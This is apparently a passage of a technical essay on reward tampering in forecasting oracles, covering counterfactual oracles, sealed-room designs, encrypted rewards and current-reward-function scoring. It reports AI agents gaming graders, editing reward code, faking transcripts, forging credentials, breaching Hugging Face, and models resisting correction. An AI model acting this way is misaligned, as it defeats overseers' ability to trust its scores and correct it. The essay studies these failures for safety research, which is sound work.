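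Liu and colleagues propose keeping the vote but allowing appeals to a trusted reviewer. Voters commit money to their verdict, and anyone who thinks the verdict is wrong can post a bond to send it to the reviewer, who can confiscate the money behind an incorrect vote. The system accepts a market only if controlling the vote would require at least as much money as an attacker could gain. In simulations based on past Polymarket and UMA data, under baseline assumptions, 99 percent of the accepted markets needed rewards of no more than about $120 to attract enough voters. The proof that manipulation is unprofitable depends on the reviewer being reliable, so the reviewer is the part of the system that needs protection.

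Bad settlements also matter to AI developers who train on Polymarket questions, as Afifi and colleagues did. A model that gave the Ukrainian deal a 9 percent chance would have scored −0.83 on that question, close to the worst possible score, and training would have pushed it toward the wrong answer.

### When bettors move the real outcome

In Bitcoin betting markets, people can change the outcome instead. On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Anyone can move the price by trading Bitcoin, and a price change of a few dollars may decide the bet.

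Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, looked for signs of this on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After the launch, net order flow (the imbalance between buying and selling) jumped by about 50 percent in the last ten seconds of each window. The jump was about 3.9 times larger when the bet was close to even. The price then partly reversed within ten seconds, as we would expect if people had pushed it temporarily rather than traded on real news.

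The researchers classed a window as manipulated if its late trading, relative to its own typical flow, was in the heaviest tenth. When the late trading in these windows went against a side that the market had given a 90 to 100 percent chance, that side lost 34 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent in normal windows. This comparison may overstate the effect of manipulation, because genuine last-second news would also cause heavy trading and make favorites lose.

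The best evidence comes from a rule change on 14 August 2026, when Polymarket began settling the contract on the average price over the final 60 seconds. A push confined to the last ten seconds then moved the settlement price only a sixth as much, and the late surge in trading largely disappeared. The 921 accounts that Dai and colleagues had identified as likely manipulators made $7.4 million in the suspect windows during the 79 days before the change, and $8,000 over an equally long period after it. Luck may explain some of this drop, because the method picks accounts that had already made money. A longer contract also seems to help. In Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, the late increase in trading was only about 7 percent, with no detectable effect on the price.

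Nobody falsified a record here, so pushing the price counts as tampering only if the contract uses the price at the deadline to measure something more lasting. Either way, a procedure that uses a share price averaged over December is harder to sway than one that uses the price at noon on 2 January. Averaging works because holding a price away from its natural level costs money every second. Averaging would do little against an oracle that could edit the price feed, since it could change sixty seconds of data as easily as ten.

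### Answer keys that AI systems can find

For questions about the past, the answer may already be on the web. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of leak during a search. The model may find a page that identifies the test, a page with the question's exact wording or source passage, or a page with the answer itself, which it then only has to copy.

Anthropic found leaks of this sort on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that require persistent web searching. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic corrected the score of a multi-agent version from 86.81 to 86.57 percent after an improved check flagged 11 "unintended solutions". Without the leaks, the system still got 8 of the 11 questions right. Anthropic also corrected the score of Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 82.62 to 82.07 percent, and 5 of its 11 flagged answers remained correct. The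 leaks barely changed either total, but about half of Sonnet's flagged answers seem to have depended on them.

Both cards link the correction to a post on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that can identify the test can search for the answer key instead of the answer, although reading the key isn't tampering.

Developers of forecasting systems have to choose between the risk of leaks and the risk of influence. If they ask about past events, the oracle may be able to find the answers online. If they ask about future events, as in *FutureWorld*, the oracle can't look up the answers, but it has an incentive to influence what gets recorded as the answer.

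### Rewarding the oracle for good outcomes

One way to discourage an oracle from causing harm is to give it a stake in the outcome people want. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, studied scoring methods of this kind for human forecasters. They call a method principal-aligned if it gives forecasters no incentive to act against the interests of the principal, the person who pays them. They identified the proper scoring rules that have this property. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) notes that the principal in this setting only observes what happens and pays, and makes no decision based on the forecasts.

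A small change to the squared-error rule shows how this can work. Suppose the bank adds 1 point whenever the company survives. Honest forecasting remains the best policy, because the bonus doesn't depend on the forecast. But if the chance of a filing is q, the expected score for honesty changes from −q(1 − q) to (1 − q)²:

| Chance of a filing | Ordinary rule | Rule with survival bonus |
|---|---|---|
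| 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.49 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An oracle that starts with a 30 percent forecast of bankruptcy gains 0.21 points under the ordinary rule by making bankruptcy certain, but loses 0.49 points with the bonus. If the bonus were smaller than 1 point, pushing the company closer to bankruptcy would still raise the oracle's score in some cases.

Shi and colleagues also found that this protection can be expensive. With n forecasters, a principal-aligned method may cost on the order of n times as much as an ordinary one in the worst case, probably because everyone who could do harm needs their own stake in the good outcome. The expense matters less for a trained oracle, because the developer rewards it with points instead of money.

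A bigger problem is that the bonus depends on the *recorded* outcome. At a 30 percent chance of a filing, forging a record of "no filing" is worth 0.21 under the ordinary rule and 0.51 with the bonus. So the bonus removes the reward for bankrupting the company but more than doubles the reward for faking its survival. Designers should use the bonus only if they trust the record. They also need to know in advance which outcome they prefer, although Shi and colleagues extend their model to allow some uncertainty about this.

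### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke instead break the connection between the answer and the outcome. Their counterfactual oracle earns reward only when nobody reads what it wrote. For the bank, it would work like this:

1. The bank asks its question, and the oracle produces a forecast o that nobody sees yet.
2. A random device decides whether to erase the answer. It does so with a small probability, say 1 percent. Call this erasure event E.
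3. If E does not happen, the oracle receives 0 and shuts down. The bank then reads the forecast.
4. If E happens, the bank never sees the forecast. An automated system stores o, waits until January, takes the outcome from a source that the designers fixed in advance, and records it as f. It then gives the oracle a reward of S(f, o), and the episode ends.

Let I_E be 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the record is accurate, so that f = F, the reward is

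R = I_E · S(F, o),

and its expected value is

P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E].

The random device sets P(E), so the oracle can't change it by choosing a different answer. With the squared-error rule, the rest works out as

E[−(F − o)² | E] = −(o − E(F | E))² − Var(F | E).

The last term, the variance, is the penalty for uncertainty. Because nobody reads an erased answer, the answer can't influence the outcome in the cases that are scored. So E(F | E, o) = E(F | E), and the variance doesn't depend on o either. The oracle can affect only the squared difference, which it reduces to zero by answering o = E(F | E), the expected outcome given that nobody reads the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke show that the same answer is best under any strictly proper scoring rule of this type.

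Setting the reward to 0 whenever somebody reads the answer removes the oracle's incentive to manipulate readers. An answer meant to persuade the bank to release the oracle can succeed only if somebody reads it, in which case the oracle gets no reward.

The drawback is that the forecast describes what would happen if the bank learned nothing from it. If the bank reads "30 percent" and calls in its loan, the real chance may rise to 45 percent. The forecast is still useful as a warning, but it doesn't predict what will happen after the bank acts.

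### An experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this gap with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When an erasure hid the forecast, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. When the forecast was public, investors and customers reacted to it, and the profit became 70 percent of that figure plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would make 6 with the forecast hidden would make 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 after a public forecast of 6.

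The network learned only from erased episodes. Its error fell to zero in those episodes but not on public forecasts. The formula implies that when a perfect counterfactual forecaster's forecasts are public, the outcome for every company is 30 percent above the forecast. If all 26 companies come up equally often, the forecaster's average squared error is about 19. For the company in the example, the only public forecast that would come true is 10.5, and a counterfactual oracle has no incentive to give it.

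The experiment confirms that this training produces the intended forecasts, even when forecasts would be partly self-fulfilling if made public. It doesn't test whether the scoring is secure, because the profits came from a formula that the network couldn't interfere with.

Using the design in practice also has some awkward requirements:

- **The scoring has to work for erased answers.** The bank can ask whether a medical treatment will work only if somebody really tests the treatment after an erasure.
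- **Nobody may ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure.** The first oracle could anticipate this, and its forecast would then include the effects of the second oracle's answer. Two banks with separate oracles could have the same problem without knowing it.
- **Learning is slow.** With a 1 percent chance of erasure, the oracle gets feedback on about one question in a hundred, and the bank goes without an answer each time.

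### The validator is the target that remains

All the reward now comes from the automated validation system, so a reward-seeking oracle has nothing else worth attacking.

The derivation shows why Armstrong and O'Rourke require that nothing can manipulate this system. The validator scores the recorded value f, so the expected reward after an erasure is really

−(o − E(f | E, o))² − Var(f | E, o).

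If the oracle can influence f, both terms depend on its actions, and it can reduce both to zero by making the record match its forecast. Erasure keeps readers from seeing the answer, but it doesn't protect the record from other kinds of interference.

The choice of scoring rule also affects which false records an oracle would gain most from creating. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that, for an outcome F and a forecast o, the rules −(F − o)² and 2oF − o² favor the same forecasts if the oracle can't influence F, since they differ only by F². If it can influence the recorded outcome, the rules are no longer equivalent. The first has a top score of 0 whatever the record. The second gives f² to a forecast that matches a recorded value of f, so an oracle asked about a share price would score highest by making the recorded price as large as it could. A rule whose top score is the same for every outcome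 at least gives the oracle no reason to prefer one false record over another.

Outsiders can corrupt the validator too. If an oracle could foresee that somebody would hold a hair dryer to the Paris sensor, its best forecast would be the heated sensor's reading. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) lists a more serious version among the design's open problems. An oracle might predict that a hostile government or AI will take over its reward signal, and give answers that benefit this future controller at the expense of its present user.

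### Could an oracle hack a simple grading system?

Wei Dai's post on the AI Alignment Forum translates the counterfactual oracle into machine-learning terms. Developers usually collect labeled examples, train a system on them, and then deploy it. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* points out that these examples become less relevant as the world changes. The alternative is to keep training the deployed system on a random sample of its real questions, chosen only after it has answered them. A system that can't predict the sample can't limit its good behavior to the questions used for training.

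In Dai's version, the oracle's answer is kept in protected storage while people or machines produce the correct label without seeing it. A program then measures the distance between the answer and the label. Dai originally argued that reward hacking can't happen if only this program has access to the answer, because such a simple calculation is secure.

Alex Turner objected in the comments that the program compares the answer with the output of a physical system that isn't causally independent of the oracle. He argued that making the grading system very hard to hack would therefore have the same weakness as boxing, since developers would still be running a system that looks for ways to hurt them.

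Dai asked whether an oracle could really hack its grade when its answer was in a memory buffer, the label came from an independent source, and the comparison used a simple metric. He accepted that it might, but the risk seemed to him much smaller than with reinforcement learning or with labels that people produce after seeing the answer.

Paul Christiano, who wrote the essay on counterfactual oversight, replied instead that gradient descent, the usual training method, won't optimize for hacking the grading system. Under the squared-error rule, training treats the recorded value f as fixed and moves the answer o toward it. If an oracle somehow changed f to match its answer, the error would be zero and training would leave the oracle unchanged. Training would neither correct the behavior nor strengthen it, whereas a reinforcement learning method would strengthen it after a high reward. Christiano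 therefore saw the danger as a problem of inner alignment, which is the problem of ensuring that a trained system pursues the objective it was trained on.

Dai took up this idea and described two systems that training might produce. One tries to reduce the real distance between its answer and the label. The other tries to reduce the number that the grading program computes, and would hack the program if it could. The two behave identically in every episode without hacking, so developers would need another method, perhaps examining their internal workings, to tell them apart.

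Dai then noticed that even the system with the better aim might cause trouble, because it could reduce the real distance by changing the label. Developers would want a system that minimizes the distance while ignoring any influence it has on the label. He called this a "rather unnatural kind of agent" and concluded that the problem was harder than he had thought. He added a note to his original post saying he had changed his mind.

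Turner's objection is strongest against the oracle that Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed, which chooses its answers to maximize reward. Christiano's reply is strongest for systems that learn from labels, where no step of training rewards a successful hack. Three years later, Turner argued that developers shouldn't expect reward training to produce a system that pursues reward, a position much closer to Christiano's. Neither offered an experiment, and the dispute still depends mainly on what kind of system the training produces.

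The buffer and the simple metric are worth having on either view. A field that accepts only a number between 0 and 1 leaves no room for instructions to the grading program. This restriction protects the bank's forecast much better than its page of reasons, because the reasons need a grader that can interpret text.

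## The stored score as target: reward signals, files and grading code

The oracle may receive a score that nobody awarded, even if the judge grades its answer fairly and the resolution procedure records the true outcome. If the bank's judge gives the oracle's reasons 0.6, a computer has to store that number, first in a memory chip and later perhaps in a file that the training program reads. Anything that alters the number in either place before training uses it changes the oracle's score.

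When designers talk about reward, they usually mean the award, which here is the judge's decision to give 0.6. But training uses the record, the number stored in the computer. A system that comes to predict the record instead of the award has an incentive to influence what happens to the chip that stores the number.

### A sealed room with one operator

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, give the fullest treatment of this problem for a system that answers a human operator. They call their design Boxed Myopic AI, where "myopic" means that the system cares only about the current episode. An episode works like this:

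1. An operator enters a room that contains the computer, and the door locks. No information can leave the room while the door is closed.
2. The system prints a text of limited length on a screen. The operator types a reply and gives a reward between 0 and 1. They repeat this for a fixed number of steps.
3. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the computer ends the episode first. It gives the system a blank message and a reward of 0 for every remaining step.
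4. The door opens and the operator may leave. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door locks again.

The computer has no connection to the outside world. Its operating system is formally verified, which means there is a mathematical proof that it behaves as specified.

The system loses reward if it sends the operator away, because each remaining step then scores zero. Suppose an episode has ten steps and the operator would give 0.7 at each. If the fourth answer persuades the operator to leave and act outside, the system loses 0.7 on each of the six remaining steps, or 4.2 points. Nothing the operator does outside can earn the system a reward in that episode.

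In a causal influence diagram of this set-up, the path from the system's answers through the outside world leads only to the rewards of later episodes, which the system isn't built to maximize. The system therefore gains nothing from power over the outside world, and Cohen and colleagues call it "unambitious". The operator is there because nobody knows how to write a program that rewards good arguments or promising research plans, and Cohen and colleagues don't count the operator as a safety measure.

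The design also has to be useful. In some episodes a human mentor, separate from the operator, chooses the answers while the system learns from them. The probability of such an episode is

min(1, η × expected information gain),

where η is a constant. As the system runs out of things to learn, the mentor takes over less and less often. Cohen and colleagues prove that the system eventually earns at least about as much reward as the mentor would, provided that its initial hypotheses include the truth about the world and the mentor.

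### Rewards "set in silicon"

The argument about the door assumes that an episode's rewards are final by the time the door opens. Cohen and colleagues first describe these rewards as set in stone, then correct this to "set in silicon". They raise the possibility that the system could trick the operator into starting a process outside that eventually changes a certain memory cell in the computer.

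This seems pointless, because the episode is over by then. But suppose the system's model of the world takes the reward for each step to be the number that the computer ends up storing. According to that model, tampering next week raises today's reward:

| What the system takes its reward to be | If nobody alters the memory | If somebody changes the memory to 1 after the door opens |
|---|---|---|
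| The number the operator gave | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The number the computer stores | 0.6 | 1 |

As with the magic box and its camera, the two models agree about everything the system has experienced, as long as nobody has altered the memory.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that good properties of a causal influence diagram don't guarantee good behavior. A diagram shows how rewards really arise, or how the designers think they do, but the system chooses its answers using its own model. Even if the bank's diagram correctly showed no useful path from the answer to the outside world, its oracle could still plan to use one.

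### A penalty on memory

Boxed Myopic AI deals with the memory cell by making the troublesome model less probable from the start. The system begins with a huge collection of world-models, which are programs that predict the operator's replies and the rewards. It gives each program a starting weight, called a prior, and adjusts the weights as evidence comes in. At the start of each episode, it picks the most probable program and plans with that one alone.

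Each program can use unlimited memory between episodes. During an episode, while it turns the system's answers into predicted rewards, it has only a fixed number of memory cells to work with, ℓ. The program's prior is proportional to

β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1,

so every additional cell makes the program less probable.

A program that predicts the operator's award has to keep track of the room, which contains a person, a screen and a computer. It can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens, and work out what happened there once it has unlimited memory again. A program that predicts the eventual contents of the memory cell has to work out what the operator will do after leaving, and whether anyone will come back to alter the cell, before it can predict the reward. Cohen and colleagues expect the second program to need more memory.

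If it takes 20 more cells, the penalty makes that program's prior about a million times smaller with β = 0.5 and 10²⁰ times smaller with β = 0.1. New evidence doesn't change the ratio between the two programs' weights as long as both predict the observed rewards equally well.

### What the theorem guarantees

A world-model is benign, roughly, if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events that the system's answers caused during the same episode. According to the eventual-benignity theorem, the probability that the system always plans with a benign model from some episode onward approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

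The proof combines three statements:

- The model that the system adopts eventually becomes almost perfectly accurate about what follows from the system's actual behavior.
- With a severe enough penalty, the adopted model eventually needs no more episode memory than a perfectly accurate model would. The probability of this approaches 1 as β approaches 0.
- Every model that is accurate enough but not benign needs more episode memory than a perfectly accurate one.

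The system can't keep adopting models that aren't benign, because those models would need both more memory than a perfectly accurate model and no more memory than that model.

The third statement is an assumption. To support it, Cohen and colleagues looked at a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning systems and found that, among those that scored above the median, memory use increased with the size of the environment. They present this as a proof of concept, and it is only distantly related to the claim about operators and memory cells.

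The assumption is also open to doubt, because a model can qualify as accurate by being right about situations that the system's behavior actually produces. The proof does not rule out a model that omits details of the room that never matter in practice and uses the freed memory for a crude theory about tampering.

Even if the assumption holds, the theorem doesn't give the number of episodes that must pass before the system becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the early episodes would be safe too, because the system can quickly learn from the mentor's episodes that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it has learned enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. The theorem doesn't give a value of β that is small enough, either. A harsher penalty also lowers the prior of the true model, so the system may need more evidence to find it.

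Nobody could build the system as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. Cohen and colleagues hope that designers can use its safety features once practical general intelligence exists.

The theorem leaves a more basic gap for the stored score, because it assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer running the algorithm. A model in which the system overwrites its score from inside the room during the episode can also count as benign, because "benign" concerns only outside events. The memory penalty doesn't help prevent this tampering, so the verified operating system has to prevent it.

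The system could still deceive the operator, as it could any other judge. Cohen and colleagues consider this failure safe enough for developers to fix by trial and error. They worry more that the system could blackmail the operator by threatening to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. But the system could carry out this threat only through the operator, who could prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving.

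### Encryption and the limits of isolation

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had proposed a more practical protection in 2012, encrypting the reward signals. If the bank's judge signs each grade with a secret key, the training program can reject any grade without a valid signature. An oracle that can write to the disk but doesn't have the key then can't give itself full marks. Each signed grade must also identify the answer it belongs to, or the oracle could copy an old high grade onto a new answer.

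Encryption protects the grade on its way from the judge to the training program. It can't help if the oracle has already misled the judge, because the judge will sign the wrong grade. It also doesn't protect the number once the training program has decrypted it. Encryption makes the key worth stealing, too, and AI agents have since stolen a key of this general kind. According to OpenAI's technical report on an incident in July 2026, agents obtained the key a software server used to sign administrator credentials, then forged credentials that the server accepted.

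Isolation weakens as systems become more capable. Designers have to block every route out of the box, and a more capable system can find routes they don't know about. Containing last year's model is therefore weak evidence that this year's can be contained. The sealed room has the same limitation, since its design blocks all *known* ways for information to travel. In a later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) say that no designer can close every loophole in the way an agent gets its reward.

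### Models that could edit their reward code

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues tested whether language models would change their own reward code. They trained models on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious cheating. In an early task, a model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. A final task, used only for testing, gave the model a mock-up of its own training code, including an editable file that calculated its reward.

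Models trained on the whole series of tasks rewrote the reward calculation in 45 of 32,768 trials. In 7 of those 45, they also altered tests that could have exposed the change. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials. When Denison and colleagues retrained models not to cheat in the early tasks, tampering became rarer but didn't disappear.

This showed that models in the habit of small cheats could go on to edit their reward code without having practiced editing it. But they did so very rarely, the researchers had designed the curriculum to encourage cheating, and the models are now several generations old.

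By 2025, commercial models were interfering with scoring without any such curriculum. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs on one set of research tasks and in 8 of 1,087 runs on a set of mostly software tasks. Sometimes the model cheated by changing the code that timed its programs. METR suggested that the rates differed so much because the model could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks.

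Later that year, researchers at Anthropic studied the side effects of such cheating in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting cheating, it tried to weaken that code about 12 percent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the wider misbehavior, although the model still cheated.

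### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two detailed accounts appeared on the same day in August. METR carried out *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with a researcher from Redwood Research, and OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with the technical report.

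The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve data called a flag, which serves as proof of success. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. An honest agent scores nothing on an impossible task, so an agent that influences the scorer could gain the entire score.

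OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they left each other messages on a server that supplied software packages. METR counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files there. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything, which amounts to having the answer key.

The agents thought this wouldn't be enough. From the published paper on ExploitGym, they concluded that the scorer would also check whether an agent had found its flag in the intended way, probably by having a model read the transcript of its run. They called agents that had already seen a forbidden flag "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to disqualify them. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways around the check:

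| Project | Part of the scoring it targeted | Progress by 13 July, according to METR |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the test software with an easier version | The task being measured | Agents built easier versions, but METR never saw the test system use one |
| Falsify transcripts and logs | The evidence the scorer would read | Agents faked some command results but found no way to erase earlier entries |
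| Interfere with grading | The scoring rule and its result | Agents gathered information but found no general way to fool the scorer |

To learn about the grading, some agents left behind programs that would report to the message board after the agents had submitted their work and stopped running. Some also risked failing their own tasks on experiments that could help others. An agent that cares only about its own score in the current episode would have no reason to take that risk if it could still succeed. But many recruits were poisoned or nearly out of time, so they had little to lose. METR also found that agents were generally inclined to help their peers.

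The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this research, and about 700 agents took part. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs would show how the scorer worked. METR concludes that learning this was a stronger motive than stealing solutions. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the investigation, says it was the most common reason the agents gave for joining when they reasoned about the attack.

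OpenAI gives more weight to the agents' search for solutions online, which it calls "a primary driver" of the incident. The Decoder, a technology news site, had also reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions. But OpenAI says that most agents already had the correct flag, and that worry about the grader kept many of them working on Hugging Face for days afterwards. This supports METR's interpretation, at least for those agents. METR's evidence has weaknesses, though, because METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

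The check that the agents expected didn't exist. OpenAI's grader looked only for the correct flag, so they could have submitted the flags they had. OpenAI reported that their efforts didn't improve their score. The agents were acting on a mistaken model of their scorer, a possibility that Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter had raised about memory cells. A designer who secures the scorer may therefore still have to deal with a system that tries to defeat a check that isn't there.

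The two organizations also describe the falsified transcripts differently. METR found faked command results in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it received from OpenAI. All the examples it noticed were small, obvious tests, though it can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. Both organizations agree that the agents were mainly trying to fool automated graders rather than people.

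### From studying the scorer to changing settings

METR's investigation covered events up to 13 July. On 19 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in storage. They used it to forge administrator credentials and then gained control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI later said, in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), that five agents changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

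Changing an evaluation's settings without permission is tampering if those settings help determine the score, but reading the grading code is not. Whether the agents also took control of the scorer depends on whether changing the settings raised any of their scores.

OpenAI traced part of this behavior to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward, which reinforced the behavior. Attempts to find hidden files or evaluation code became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the main model in the incident. This fits Turner's account of reward and doesn't show that the model wanted reward for its own sake. Whether it did makes little difference to a developer whose grading code is under attack.

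OpenAI had also given some of the agents far more time to reason than its products allow, and had left out many of the safeguards its customers get. In a later test, OpenAI found that its usual instructions and software could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. It also says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Some agents refused to take part, and at least one called the attack "clearly unethical".

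The Decoder reports that Anthropic has disclosed incidents in which agents escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

### When a system can only answer

All the agents in the July incident had tools that let them run commands, write files and send requests to other computers. The models that altered scoring code in 2024 and 2025 could also edit files or have their code run. These cases don't show that a system limited to written answers could change its stored score, because displaying text doesn't change stored files.

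Such a system would need a person or a computer to act on its answer. In Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter's example, the operator leaves the room and starts a process without understanding where it leads. A computer can act much faster. If the oracle answers programming questions and the scorer tests each answer by running it, the oracle's code runs on the scoring machine. The bank's number-only forecast carries little risk of this, but its page of reasons could be dangerous if the oracle can attach a spreadsheet and the grading software runs any code in it.

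The evidence from agents is most relevant to question-answering systems that use tools before they reply. If the bank's oracle can run calculations on a computer that shares services with the scoring system, it starts out much like the July agents, which began in closed sandboxes without internet access.

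## Scoring answers by the current reward function

Encryption and sealed rooms are meant to keep an oracle away from its scorer. Another remedy lets the oracle reach the scorer but removes what it could gain by controlling it. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter prefer this approach in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to find ways around most defenses.

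An ordinary reward maximizer that chooses an answer at time k tries to maximize the expected value of

Σ R(S_t; Θ_t),

where the sum runs over the steps from k to the end of the episode. S_t is again the state of the world at time t, and Θ_t is the setting of the scoring rule at that time. The system can gain by making the later settings more generous. The remedy changes one subscript:

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k).

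Now the rule in force when the system chooses scores every later outcome, so changing the rule later doesn't raise the system's score. The system would still benefit if Θ_k gave higher scores, but it can't change those settings at time k because they are already fixed. In the reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues call this "current-RF optimization", where RF stands for reward function.

A version of the bank's oracle that plans ahead would use the rule like this:

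1. On the day of the question, it copies the scoring program as it then stands.
2. For each answer it is considering, it predicts what will happen until the end of the episode.
3. It runs each predicted outcome through the copy and adds up the scores.
4. It gives the answer with the highest total.
5. When the next question arrives, it makes a new copy of whatever program is then in force.

Suppose one possible answer would get a technician to edit the formula before 2 January so that every forecast earns full marks. An ordinary maximizer predicts full marks for that answer and gives it. The oracle with the copy scores the same future using December's formula, so the edit doesn't affect the result. Overwriting the stored score wouldn't help either, because this oracle doesn't try to predict it.

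The oracle needs a model that predicts consequences. It also needs query access to the reward function, meaning it can obtain the score the function would give an imagined outcome. With this access, it doesn't have to infer its goal from its rewards, unlike the agent in Cohen and colleagues' magic-box example.

### From Gödel machines to current rewards

Everitt and colleagues think Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter this problem, in *Gödel Machines* (2003). A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is more useful, according to its current utility function, than leaving the code alone. It can even replace that function, as long as the new version is "provably better according to the old" one.

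Scoring by the current reward function protects the function but not its inputs. Schmidhuber's example of a utility function adds up the reward inputs the machine receives from outside. The machine has no reason to rewrite that sum, but if it could prove that a plan would forge the inputs, the sum would count the forged rewards as real success.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, described agents that apply a utility function directly to their history of actions and observations rather than maximizing a reward signal. He called them observation-utility maximizers and allowed them to be uncertain about which utility function is right. Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* explains why they are safer. An ordinary system predicts the score its scoring subsystem will give, so it gains by manipulating the subsystem. An observation-utility agent uses its current subsystem to evaluate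 the plan.

Hibbard (2011) proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an agent that judges changes in this way will not choose to modify its utility function. He assumed that the agent changes itself only for a strict gain, because changing takes effort.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showed that it also matters who the agent expects to choose its later actions. They compared three kinds of agent:

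| Agent | Function that judges the future | Expected chooser of later actions | Attitude to modifying itself | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The later one | Either its present or its modified self | Seeks it | Cares only about surviving to enjoy its full marks |
| Ignorant | The present one | Its present self | Indifferent | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | The present one | Its modified self | Avoids harmful changes | Resists correction |

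In one example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface that lets it type a command instead of a move and replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent types the command. A realistic agent predicts that its later self would then have no reason to play well and would lose games. Because its current utility function gives lost games a low score, it does not type the command.

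"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" proves that every optimal realistic agent makes only harmless modifications in the situations its own behavior leads to. Hibbard had proved a weaker result, that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, which is also true of ignorant agents. The newer theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly which actions will modify it and how. A real system would have to learn this, perhaps from mistakes.

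In 2016, a system that ignored changes to its aim looked defective. By 2021, Everitt and colleagues were presenting a version of this as a reasonable design choice, because such a system also has no reason to prevent those changes. They call this design TI-ignoring and the alternative TI-considering, after the time inconsistency that arises when a system's aim changes. For example, an agent that scores by the current rule might push rocks into the goal area, then push them out again once the rule favors diamonds. A TI-considering system takes such reversals into account when it plans, while a TI-ignoring system plans as if its present aim will last.

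### Ten questions and a grader that can change

Suppose a question-answering system gets ten questions in an episode, and each honest answer scores 0.8. The system could instead answer the first question with a text that scores 0 but persuades a technician to alter the grading program so that it gives every later answer a 1.

An ordinary reward maximizer tampers because its expected score is 0 + 9 × 1 = 9 points with tampering and 8 with honesty. Tampering loses 0.8 points on the answer used to tamper and gains 0.2 on each later one, so it raises the expected total whenever more than four questions follow.

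A change-ignoring system scores all ten answers with the original program and assumes that it will keep trying to score well on that program. It expects 0 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 from tampering and 8 from answering honestly, so it stays honest. A change-considering system makes the same decision. It predicts that once the grader gives 1 to every answer, it will have no reason to answer well, so it expects at most 7.2 from tampering.

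The two designs lead to different behavior when somebody changes the grader for a good reason. Suppose the original grader rewards padding, and the designer plans to correct this after the first question. Answers that suit the corrected grader would score only 0.2 under the original one. The oracle could prevent the correction by adding a misleading paragraph about how well the grader works, which would lower its score by 0.1 points.

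The change-considering system predicts that it will write answers to suit the new grader after the correction. Accepting the correction would score 0.8 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.6 by the old standard, and resisting it would score 8 − 0.1 = 7.9, so the system resists.

The change-ignoring system predicts that it will keep writing padded answers after the correction. It calculates 8.0 for accepting the correction and 7.9 for resisting it, so it accepts. The designers deliberately built in this wrong prediction. At the second question, the system will in fact copy the corrected grader and start writing answers to score well on it.

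| System | Honest answers | Tampering | Accepting the correction | Resisting the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
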